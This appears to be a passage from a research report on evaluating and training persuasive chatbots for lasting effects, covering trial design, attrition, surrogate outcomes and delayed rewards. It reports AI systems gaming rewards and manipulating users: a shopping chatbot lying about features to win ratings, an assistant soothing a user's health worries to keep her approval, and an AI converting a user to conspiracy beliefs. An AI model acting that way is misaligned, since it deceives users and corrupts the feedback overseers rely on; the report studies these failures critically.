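1. Choose the main outcome and the date for measuring it, and publish both in advance. Here it could be going a week without smoking, three months after the chat.
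2. Ask everyone who agrees to take part how much they smoke and how much they want to quit.
3. Assign each person at random to a chatbot that presses for an answer, one that draws out reasons, or one that talks about something unrelated, such as cooking.
4. Repeat the questions right after the chat, about a week later, and again after one to three months.
5. Compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who closed the chat early. Those who sit through a pushy conversation are probably the most willing to quit, so leaving out the others would flatter the pushy chatbot.

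The same design works for comparing two versions of a model. Either way, each person should stay with one version, because someone who gets the pushy chatbot on Monday and the gentle one on Thursday can't show the lasting effect of either. The version should also stay the same throughout the study. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, and note that many long experiments test a product that its developers keep updating. The result then reflects a series of changes.

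The cooking group is the control, which the study by Carrillo and colleagues lacked. Everyone in that study discussed their assigned topic with one of four models, so its results can be used to compare the models but not to measure how much any of them changed people's views. A control group with no chat at all would instead test whether the chatbot is better than nothing.

Fixing the main outcome in advance stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best. If a tactic has no effect, a study that tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on whether disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, limited this risk by grouping outcomes into families beforehand and applying Holm's correction within each. In a family of five,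 the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails.

Each survey can show something different:

| Time of survey | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Before the chat | Whether the groups started out alike, and who already wanted to quit |
| Right after | The immediate effect, including any agreement given to please the chatbot or end the chat |
| About a week later | What remains once the pressure and mood of the chat have passed, and whether people have taken a first step |
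| One to three months later | What remains after cravings, setbacks and other people's opinions, and whether a new habit has held |

Having both later surveys also helps to distinguish an effect that fades steadily from one that drops quickly and then levels off. But a survey about smoking is also a reminder to quit. Researchers can check whether this reminder affects the results by having a random half of each group skip the one-week survey, then seeing whether that half does worse at three months.

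### What to measure

A single question about attitudes would miss much of what matters about a lasting change. The main things to measure are:

| Measure | Example for the stop-smoking chatbot |
|---|---|
| Attitude | "How much do you want to quit, from 0 to 100?" |
| Certainty | "How sure are you of that answer?" |
| Resistance to a counter-argument | Give a good argument for putting off quitting, then repeat the first question |
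| Observed behaviour | A breath or saliva test for recent smoking |
| Regret | "Do you wish you hadn't had that conversation?" |
| Endorsement | Explain how the chatbot tried to persuade the user, then ask whether they stand by their decision |

A counter-argument may change people's minds, and explaining the chatbot's methods reveals the purpose of the study, so both belong at the end of the last survey.

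People can have no regrets about a decision without endorsing how they were persuaded. For example, someone may be glad to have quit but resent how the chatbot got them to do it. When a conversation concerns facts, researchers also need to check whether people's beliefs are accurate, as the Claude users who kept their false beliefs show.

Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret and progress towards a person's goals, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. A questionnaire about life as a whole makes more sense for an assistant someone uses every day than for one ten-minute chat about cigarettes, which is unlikely to change the score much.

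Researchers can stop people from simply repeating an earlier answer by varying the details of a task but keeping its structure. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did this in their shopping task by keeping the same product categories in both waves but changing some of the products.

### Wanting to please the researcher

People who have just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for quitting can guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will adjust their answers to help. This is called a demand effect. The cooking group gets no such hint, so the resulting difference between the groups looks like persuasion.

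Demand effects can also make persuasion seem to fade faster than it does. Suppose the chat raises people's wish to quit by 7 points, and politeness adds another 3 to the answers they give right after it. If the real effect later falls to 4 points and politeness no longer affects the answers, the measured persistence ratio is 4/10, or 0.4, while the true ratio is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Experiments suggest that experimenter demand effects are usually modest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) gave participants in 11 standard tasks hints about what the researchers wanted, and used their responses to estimate how far demand could shift the results. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science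 experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling them the experimenter's intent didn't alter the results. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

Demand effects are unlikely to account for all of a 10-point change, but they could account for most of a 3-point one. They may be worse outside online surveys. The World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects* describes an evaluation of business plans in which firms overstated how many people they employed. In another study it mentions, families over-reported school attendance, and the control group did so more than the group receiving help. Misreporting can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

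A follow-up that looks like a separate survey avoids much of this. The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth used a market research company whose members regularly receive survey invitations. The invitation mentioned only the pay and the expected length. The follow-up had its own consent form and began with questions about demographics and unrelated issues before the relevant ones. If participants don't notice the connection, those who had the persuasive chat can guess what the researchers want to hear no better than the control group can.

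The disguised survey also doesn't involve the chatbot, so Anna could say that she never meant to quit, and doing so wouldn't restart the conversation she was trying to end. The disguise works less well for unusual topics, since someone who has discussed selling kidneys with a chatbot will probably notice when a second survey brings it up.

### How many people a follow-up needs

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

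n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the effect the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect really is that big.

With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 98 people per group. If 40% of the effect persists at follow-up, detecting the remaining 4 points takes about 613 people per group, because dividing the effect by 2.5 multiplies the required sample by 2.5², or 6.25. If half the participants return, the study must start with about 1,225 people per group.

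A developer usually wants to know more than whether any effect remains, and other questions need even larger samples:

| Aim of the follow-up | People who must answer, per group | People to recruit if half return |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a later effect of 4 points | 613 | 1,225 |
| Tell apart two tactics with later effects of 4 and 2 points | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| Show that an effect has practically gone (within 2 points of zero) | 2,680 | 5,350 |

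The last row is for an equivalence test, which *Toward Meaningful Transparency* also used. Researchers decide in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, then check whether the margin of error lies entirely within that range. The figure in this row assumes the true effect is zero.

Even a study that can detect a 4-point effect won't measure persistence precisely. With 613 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, so if the estimate is 4 points, the true effect could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.8. If the immediate effect was exactly 10 points, the persistence ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68.

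Surveying people before the chat can reduce how many participants a study needs. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The study then needs about 313 people per group in the final survey instead of 613. The reduction is usually smaller after longer delays, because people's answers drift further from their first ones.

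### People who don't come back

Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't help if the people who return differ from those who don't. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, chosen to represent Italian adults, but only 814 completed all four chats. People willing to talk to a chatbot every week for a month may respond to one differently from other people.

Dropout is most harmful when it depends on both the tactic and the result. In an invented example, a pushy chatbot has no effect on smoking, and 200 of 1,000 people quit in both its group and the comparison group. But people who promised the chatbot they would quit and kept smoking are embarrassed and tend to ignore the follow-up, while those who quit are keen to report it.

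| | Pushy chatbot | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Quitters who return | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Smokers who return | 360 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Total who return | 500 | 500 |
| Quit rate among those who return | 28% | 20% |

The chatbot appears to raise the quit rate by 8 percentage points. Both groups have the same return rate, so checking that rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

Follow-up analyses commonly include only the people who respond. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, the researchers emailed a survey link on day 14, sent a WhatsApp reminder, and excluded anyone who hadn't responded by day 16. This is reasonable only if the people excluded would have shown the same effect as those who responded.

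Another approach is to assume the worst about missing people, as smoking studies often do by counting them all as smokers. In the example, this would give quit rates of 14% for the chatbot group and 10% for the control group, which is still a false gain of 4 points.

Reporting bounds is more honest. The effect would be +54 points if all the missing people in the chatbot group had quit and none in the control group had, and −46 points under the opposite assumption. The true effect must lie between these, but the range is too wide to help the developer. A method devised by the economist David Lee gives narrower bounds by trimming the group with the higher return rate. It assumes that a tactic doesn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely. The pushy chatbot does both, bringing back quitters and driving away smokers, so Lee's method would wrongly give a single estimate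 of 8 points.

Among participants who return for the follow-up, weighting gives more influence to those who resemble the dropouts. If a quarter of people under 30 return, each one counts as four. This corrects for differences recorded before the chat, such as age or how much someone smoked, but not for later causes of dropout, such as embarrassment about a relapse in week six.

The most reliable remedy is to try harder to reach a random sample of the missing people, perhaps by phoning them and paying them more. In the example, 60 of the 500 missing people in the chatbot group (12%) had quit, compared with 100 of 500 (20%) in the control group. If the researchers reached everyone in a large enough sample, they would find about those rates. Combining them with the original answers gives a quit rate of 20% in both groups, so the false effect disappears.

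### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

A developer who updates a model every few weeks may not want to wait three months for each result. A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one, as when doctors use tumour size to judge a treatment meant to prolong life. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single prediction of the later outcome.

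The method needs two sets of data. One is the new experiment, with randomly assigned tactics and early measures but no later outcome. The other could be records of past users, with the same early measures and the later outcome. The past records show how likely someone with particular early answers is to have quit three months on. The researchers then calculate that probability for everyone in the new experiment and compare the averages of the groups. In the simplest version,

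predicted later effect = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

where each γ (gamma) is the weight that the past records give to an early measure.

The prediction is right only under three assumptions. The first is that the new experiment assigned people to tactics randomly, or as good as randomly once their recorded characteristics are taken into account. The second, comparability, is that the same early answers lead to the same later outcomes, on average, in both sets of data. The third, surrogacy, is that the early measures capture the tactic's whole effect, so that once we know someone's early answers, knowing which tactic they received would not help us predict their later outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where something unrecorded, such as a user's readiness to quit, would otherwise bias the prediction.

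Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme that had follow-up data for nine years. In Riverside, it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the whole period. They set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this figure from early data on employment, earnings and welfare, with weights from three other places:

| Data used | Early effect on employment | Predicted nine-year effect |
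|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the true effect, while the early effect alone was nearly twice the true effect. With only three months of data, the index was badly wrong. Nobody could have known that 18 months was long enough without the nine-year results, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have already worked in similar programmes. The test was also slightly easier than it looks, because the nine-year average included the first 18 months.

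*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after one month, an index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, a targeting policy that optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

#### Why pressure breaks the prediction

Suppose past users had ordinary chats with the stop-smoking chatbot, and 40% of those who said "I'll quit" had quit three months later, compared with 10% of the rest. The developer now tests a version that presses users for an answer, and the only early measure is whether they say "I'll quit".

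| Per 1,000 users | Ordinary chat | Pressing for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I'll quit" | 500 | 700 |
| Predicted to have quit at three months | 250 | 310 |
| Have actually quit at three months | 250 | 250 |

The index predicts a gain of 6 percentage points because it treats the 200 extra people who agreed like everyone else who said yes. But these people, like Anna, agreed to end the chat, and 10% of them quit, the same share as if they hadn't agreed. Among all 700 who said yes under pressure, 220 quit, or about 31% instead of 40%. This violates surrogacy, which requires people who gave the same early answer to quit at the same rate whichever tactic was used. If the pressure also put off 30 people who would otherwise have quit, the true effect would be −3 points, and the index would still predict +6.

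Testing more users wouldn't correct this error. A developer couldn't detect it from the two datasets either, because neither contains the tactic, the early answer and the later outcome for the same people. Athey and colleagues provide bounds for a developer willing to guess how badly surrogacy fails. If pressing could change the quit rate by up to 8 points among people who gave the same answer, and the other assumptions held, the true effect here could be between about −2 and +14 points.

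They give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the website would reduce the error. For the chatbot, it would be useful to also measure how certain users are, whether they felt pressured and, above all, whether a week later they have done anything about quitting. But past records can't show what feeling pressured predicts if the chatbot never pressured anyone.

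#### How often early results mislead

For ordinary product changes, early results are often good enough. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

Early measures do not always predict later ones. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts also warned of "metric gaming". Engagement after 7 days may predict engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but not once a team starts sending notifications every seventh day to raise the 7-day figure. A chatbot that presses people to say "I'll quit" raises its early measure in much the same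 way. The reassuring figures from Netflix therefore may not apply to an agent that has learned to raise the early measure directly. They also concern business results rather than what users think or do elsewhere.

A developer who has run many experiments can check whether tactics with larger immediate effects also have larger later ones. But measuring both effects in the same people exaggerates the link. If one group happens to contain people who are unusually keen to quit, both its early and later results will look good, whatever the tactic. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, but even a few such experiments can show whether early effects reliably predict later ones.

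### Contacting users again

People who join a paid study expect surveys, but someone who opened an app because they wanted a cigarette may not want a company to have a record of it three months later. Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that follow-up is too noisy and intrusive to guide training and could encourage surveillance. They reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape users' lives without anyone checking the results. They propose follow-ups that are opt-in and collect as little data as possible.

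The timing of the consent request also affects the validity of the results. If the developer asks after the chat, people who liked the conversation will probably agree more often, and the groups will differ from the start. Asking before random assignment avoids this, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of all users, and it can mean asking many people. If one user in ten opts in, the developer has to ask about 12,250 users per group to find 1,225 volunteers for each.

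The developer may need to keep only a random code, the assigned tactic and the survey answers, and could delete the link to the user's account after the last survey. Transcripts are much riskier. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out that detailed conversations about health or politics can identify someone even without their name. They suggest different levels of access to such data instead of publishing every transcript by default.

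A disguised follow-up is in tension with informed consent because it works only if people don't recognise it. A reasonable compromise is to tell people at the start that they may receive other surveys and that researchers may link their answers, then explain the connection afterwards. Skipping consent altogether isn't acceptable. Wardle and colleagues cite the experiment that used persuasive chatbots on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without permission, which drew a quick response from the University of Zurich's ethics board.

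The follow-up shouldn't come from the chatbot. A message asking "Are you still off cigarettes?" is another attempt at persuasion, and it has users report to the agent they made the promise to.

### What single-conversation experiments leave out

Some researchers think the usual experiment, with one chat between two surveys, misses much of how AI persuasion works, even with a follow-up. Wardle and colleagues argue that every conversation with a chatbot takes its own course, so a chatbot isn't a fixed treatment like a leaflet. People's responses also depend on what they think the chatbot is. In transcripts from the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive about official sources, and one was sick of talking to "a pile of wires". Average belief change reveals little about such people, so Wardle and colleagues want researchers to interview them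 later and check whether the argument hardened their views.

Random assignment can still measure the average effect of a chatbot whose conversations all differ, just as it can for human canvassers. It is less useful for explaining the effect. The transcripts of angry conversations show that some people resisted, but not that their beliefs grew stronger.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, raise a different problem with these experiments, which guarantee a persuasive conversation that might never happen in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew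 they were in a study and might see persuasive content, but not what it would be.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely significant. A single openly persuasive chat in the final survey moved opinions by 0.36 among participants who had used an unmodified assistant. One reason for the difference is that 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's app. But among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The sentences about basic income typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

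Part of the gap may also be due to timing. The open chat's effect was measured immediately, whereas many people had seen the hidden arguments days or weeks before the last survey. If the open chat's effect had faded to 40% of its initial size, as in the studies of political opinions, it would have been about 0.14, or four times the effect of the hidden arguments instead of ten. Separately, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it positively. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, a persistence ratio of 0.6.

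The long trial also revealed a drawback that a single chat would probably not have shown. People who had received the hidden arguments used and trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did, but they were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A single-chat experiment is therefore more informative for some agents than for others. Nearly everyone who opens a stop-smoking app will talk about quitting, so an experiment in which every participant has that conversation is fairly realistic. For a general assistant, researchers also need to know how often the subject comes up. In Velez's trial, only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration.

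## Training on later outcomes and the risks of rewarding durability

A developer with good follow-up results can use them to choose between two finished chatbots. Training a chatbot on those results is harder because it requires a score for each conversation rather than an average for each group.

### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

Late scores are scarce and mostly reflect things other than the conversation. Whether someone is smoking in three months depends on their partner, their job and the price of cigarettes as well as on ten minutes with a chatbot. If a better tactic raises agreement from 50% to 60%, and quitting at three months from 10% to 12%, a developer needs about 380 users per tactic to detect the difference in agreement but about 3,800 to detect the difference in quitting (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). If one user in ten opts in to a follow-up,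 detecting the difference in quitting takes about 38,000 conversations per tactic.

The results also arrive late. If the developer updates the chatbot every two weeks, the three-month results describe a version about six updates old.

Even an accurate score doesn't show which message led to it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, notes that when one score covers a whole task, a mistake at the third step and dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty. In Ben's chat, the greeting would get as much credit as the question that led him to add up what he spent on cigarettes.

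*TRACE* (2026) describes two established remedies. One redistributes a late reward to the decisions that made the outcome predictable. The other, potential-based reward shaping, gives a small reward whenever the situation improves. For example, a model might estimate Ben's chance of quitting after each message:

| Point in the conversation | Estimated chance of quitting | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | |
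| After the greeting | 10% | 0 |
| After the question about costs | 25% | +0.15 |
| After a clumsy reminder about lung cancer | 22% | −0.03 |
| Three months later, Ben has quit | 100% | +0.78 |

The rewards add up to 0.90, which is the outcome (1) minus the first estimate (0.10). If Ben hadn't quit, the last reward would have been −0.22 and the total −0.10. The total depends only on the real outcome and a starting estimate that the chatbot can't influence, so even a bad estimator doesn't change which policy is best. But if a developer drops the last row to avoid waiting for the outcome, the remaining rewards are for raising the estimate.

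Many methods for "delayed" rewards measure outcomes only a few messages later. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to give emotional support, describes the trade-off in choosing how much of a conversation to score. Scoring the change after one reply makes the cause clear but can miss slower effects, while scoring a long stretch mixes in the effects of later replies. As a compromise, the paper's method simulates the conversation a short way ahead. Anderson and colleagues warn that when outcomes are distant and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, which for a chatbot is usually approval or engagement.

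### Combining early and late signals

Spotify, the audio streaming service, has a similar problem with podcasts. Some shows attract many first-time listeners and lose nearly all of them, much as a pushy chatbot collects promises. Spotify's researchers therefore developed a system that ranks a show by

(chance that someone who sees it starts listening) × (days that person is then expected to listen, out of 60)

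A show that 10% of people try, and then listen to on 3 days, scores 0.3. One that 6% try and listen to on 8 days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher even though fewer people try it. To estimate the number of days, the system used data only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, so a new show got a default value for two months regardless of how its first listeners behaved.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, found a way to shorten the wait. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one where a program must repeatedly choose between options and learns only about those it picks. Their program forecasts each show's 60-day total and updates the forecast daily. With a single early measure, such as listening days in the first week, the update works like this:

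new forecast = old forecast + K × (early listening observed − early listening expected)

K = C / (V + N/n)

C is the covariance between early listening and the 60-day total across past shows. V is the variance of early listening between shows, N is its variance between individual listeners, and n is the number of listeners so far. Suppose C is 0.6, V is 0.2 and N is 2, and a new show's early listening is half a day above expectations. With 10 listeners, K is 1.5 and the forecast rises by 0.75 days. With 1,000 listeners, K is almost 3 and the forecast rises by about 1.5 days, because the good start is less likely to be luck.

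The program then draws a random value from the plausible range for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. A new show has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw, and the program can then learn how well it does.

With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows in 60-day listening, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives in simulations based on real listening records. A program that waited for full results had none to guide its choices for the first 60 days. One that used only whether people came back the day after discovering a show did about as well as their method for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows.

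Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in an extended paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, report a two-month test on hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The test compared the updated forecasts, without the random draws, with the system that waited 60 days. With the updated forecasts, each recommendation of a new show led to over 50% more listening days in the following 60 days. Across all shows the gain was 7%, but first listens per recommendation fell slightly, so a developer who judged the test by first listens alone might have rejected the better system.

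A chatbot developer could use the same method to choose between a few tactics or versions. Like the surrogate index, it relies on early measures, but it also corrects its forecasts as the real outcomes come in. The forecasts still depend heavily on past data. When Zhang and colleagues removed what the program had learned from earlier shows, it did about as badly as a method that waits for the real outcomes.

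That dependence is riskier for a chatbot because training pushes it towards anything that raises its early signals, including tactics the past data never covered. A podcast doesn't change much in response to its forecast. Spotify's outcome is also a form of continued use, so the test shows that a program can learn from a delayed reward but doesn't show whether listeners were better off.

### Simulating the consequences

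A model can also simulate the consequences of a conversation in seconds. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which an evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

They start from the idea that a rating given at the end of a chat is partly a prediction. A customer who has just chosen a television rates the advice by how good she expects the television to be, and the chatbot can influence what she expects. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing the chat:

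foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the user believes in

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that a separate world model predicts

Here s is the state of the world after the chat, such as which features the television has, and z is the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state z would.

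Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution, so a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot falsely claims that the shop's television has 8K, and she buys it, 95% sure that it does. The foresight value of the purchase, based on her belief at the time, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The hindsight value, based on what the television actually has, is −1. If the chatbot had told the truth, she would have bought nothing and both values would have been 0, so a foresight reward favors the lie and a hindsight reward penalizes it. Her beliefs still affect the hindsight value because they determine what she buys, but the chatbot can't increase that value just by raising her hopes.

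The training works as follows:

1. The program creates a shopping scenario with three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the details, but the simulated customer has to ask.
2. The customer, played by a language model, talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or none.
3. The world model, also a language model, works out what happens next, such as whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
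4. A language model acting as judge sees two such interactions with their outcomes and picks the one with better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the preferred interaction.

The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They also trained chatbots on immediate feedback, with the judge choosing before it saw any outcome. They call this RLHF, although the feedback came from a language model rather than people.

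They measured how well customers did with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable one cost $1,000 scores 0.8. These are results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with simulated customers:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
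|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with a large model simulating outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the small model simulating outcomes itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied but sold them the wrong products. In one example, it said that two of three products had 8K resolution, while the version trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

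Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
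|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Once people knew the outcome, the other chatbot's rating fell by more than a point. The differences in the last three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

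This is some of the best evidence that a later judgement can improve training, but the judgement came only a few minutes later. Participants were shopping for an assigned requirement and didn't have to use the television they chose. Those who bought nothing got no new information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating.

### Why attitudes are harder to simulate

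The method suits purchases because researchers can check the chatbot's claims against a table of product features, but they have no similar way to check whether Anna will want to quit in March, or what someone will think of immigration after a month of hearing other people's views.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator needn't encourage deception. If the simulator works out the facts without reading the conversation, nothing the chatbot writes can affect its mistakes. The results with the small simulator support this for shopping. But a simulator can't predict Anna's attitude in March without reading the conversation that was supposed to change it. The chatbot could then learn which phrases make the simulator predict a change, whether or not they affect Anna.

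A simulator can also go wrong without the chatbot exploiting it. In the earlier invented example, pressing users for an answer won the most agreement but the least that lasted. Suppose the simulator assumes that half of all agreements last, however the chatbot won them:

| Tactic | Users who agree | Lasting agreement in the simulation | Actual lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press for an answer | 60% | 30% | 21% |
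| Give arguments | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Draw out the user's own reasons | 40% | 20% | 32% |

Training on the simulated results would favour pressing users, just as rewarding agreement would. The developer would think the chatbot was learning from outcomes three months later, but the simulated outcomes would only be the agreement figures divided by two. Only a follow-up with real users could reveal the mistake.

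There is also the question of how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues show that if an evaluator sees the true consequences up to step N, and each step's reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, ignoring everything later changes the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

With one step per day, γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 90 days could leave out up to 40 of a possible 100 points of discounted reward. Three months is enough to judge a television purchase, but it may be too short to judge a decision to quit smoking or leave a marriage. The formula also assumes that the evaluator sees what actually happens, so simulating more steps doesn't help if the simulation is wrong.

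### Is a lasting change worth rewarding?

Even a developer who could measure later outcomes perfectly would have to decide which ones to reward. The obvious choice is to reward changes that last. This makes sense for a stop-smoking app, because people download it to be non-smokers next year, and promises like Anna's would no longer be rewarded.

Persistence is a worse goal when it isn't clear that the change was good. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept them, so many of those conversations would have earned a reward for persistence. Dependence can last too. In Kirk's trial, people grew more attached to the relationship-seeking AI over the month even as they found it less engaging.

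Rewarding persistence could also favour beliefs that resist correction. Suppose a chatbot convinces two groups of smokers that a nicotine spray is safe, and a regulator later withdraws the spray because it damages the heart. The share who think it safe falls from 70% to 10% in one group, but only to 65% in the other, because the chatbot had told that group that regulators work for the tobacco industry. Training that rewards persistence would make that kind of warning more common. The penalty for changing one's mind that Zeng and colleagues used has a similar flaw, since it doesn't distinguish breaking a promise from learning something new.

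This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. The tactics it predicts could include discrediting other sources, making a belief part of someone's identity, or encouraging them to avoid friends who disagree.

Developers could reward other things instead:

| Goal | What a follow-up would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the user's beliefs fit the evidence | Many decisions have no correct answer |
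| Later endorsement | Whether users stand by the change once they know how the chatbot persuaded them | The chatbot may have changed what they endorse |
| Progress on the user's own goals | Whether users are closer to a goal they set before the chat | The goal may be unwise or out of date |
| Openness to new evidence | Whether good counter-evidence moves users more than bad | It is hard to measure for each user |

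Accuracy is the best protection against the problem with the spray, and it works well when the subject is a conspiracy theory or a product's features. But it doesn't settle whether Ben should value his money more than his cigarettes. A chatbot could also give someone only true beliefs and still mislead them by omitting the drawbacks.

A developer could measure openness by showing half of the users a strong argument against their new view and the other half a weak one. If the strong argument moves people by 12 points and the weak one by 2, they are responding to the quality of the argument. If neither moves them, their view is more durable but probably less reasonable. The same test could detect a chatbot that leaves people so unsure of themselves that any argument moves them.

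Progress on a user's goals is a natural reward for coaching, as long as the user sets the goals before the chatbot can suggest easier ones. But people also abandon goals for good reasons, and a chatbot rewarded only for progress on the original goals would have an incentive to talk them out of quitting.

### Preferences that the AI can change

Later endorsement is an appealing reward because it leaves the verdict to the user, but an assistant can influence that verdict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant has learned to soothe her worries about her health rather than nag her about vegetables. Alice ends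 up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. They write θ (theta) for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgements, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The reward for an action becomes R_θ, so the same action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another, and the AI's actions can change θ. The developer then has to choose whose judgement to add up over the H steps of the interaction:

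- at each moment: the sum of R_θt
- at the end: the sum of R_θH
- at the start: the sum of R_θ0

In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this −100 beforehand, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure +100.

| Whose judgement counts | What the highest-scoring AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive |
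| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |

A survey that asks Bob three months later, "Do you stand by your decision?" uses his judgement at the end, which gives the AI the most freedom to influence him. Liang's shoppers also gave their second rating at the end, but they were judging whether a television had a feature, which the chatbot couldn't change.

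Relying on the original judgement isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into a life he then hates and keeps him there.

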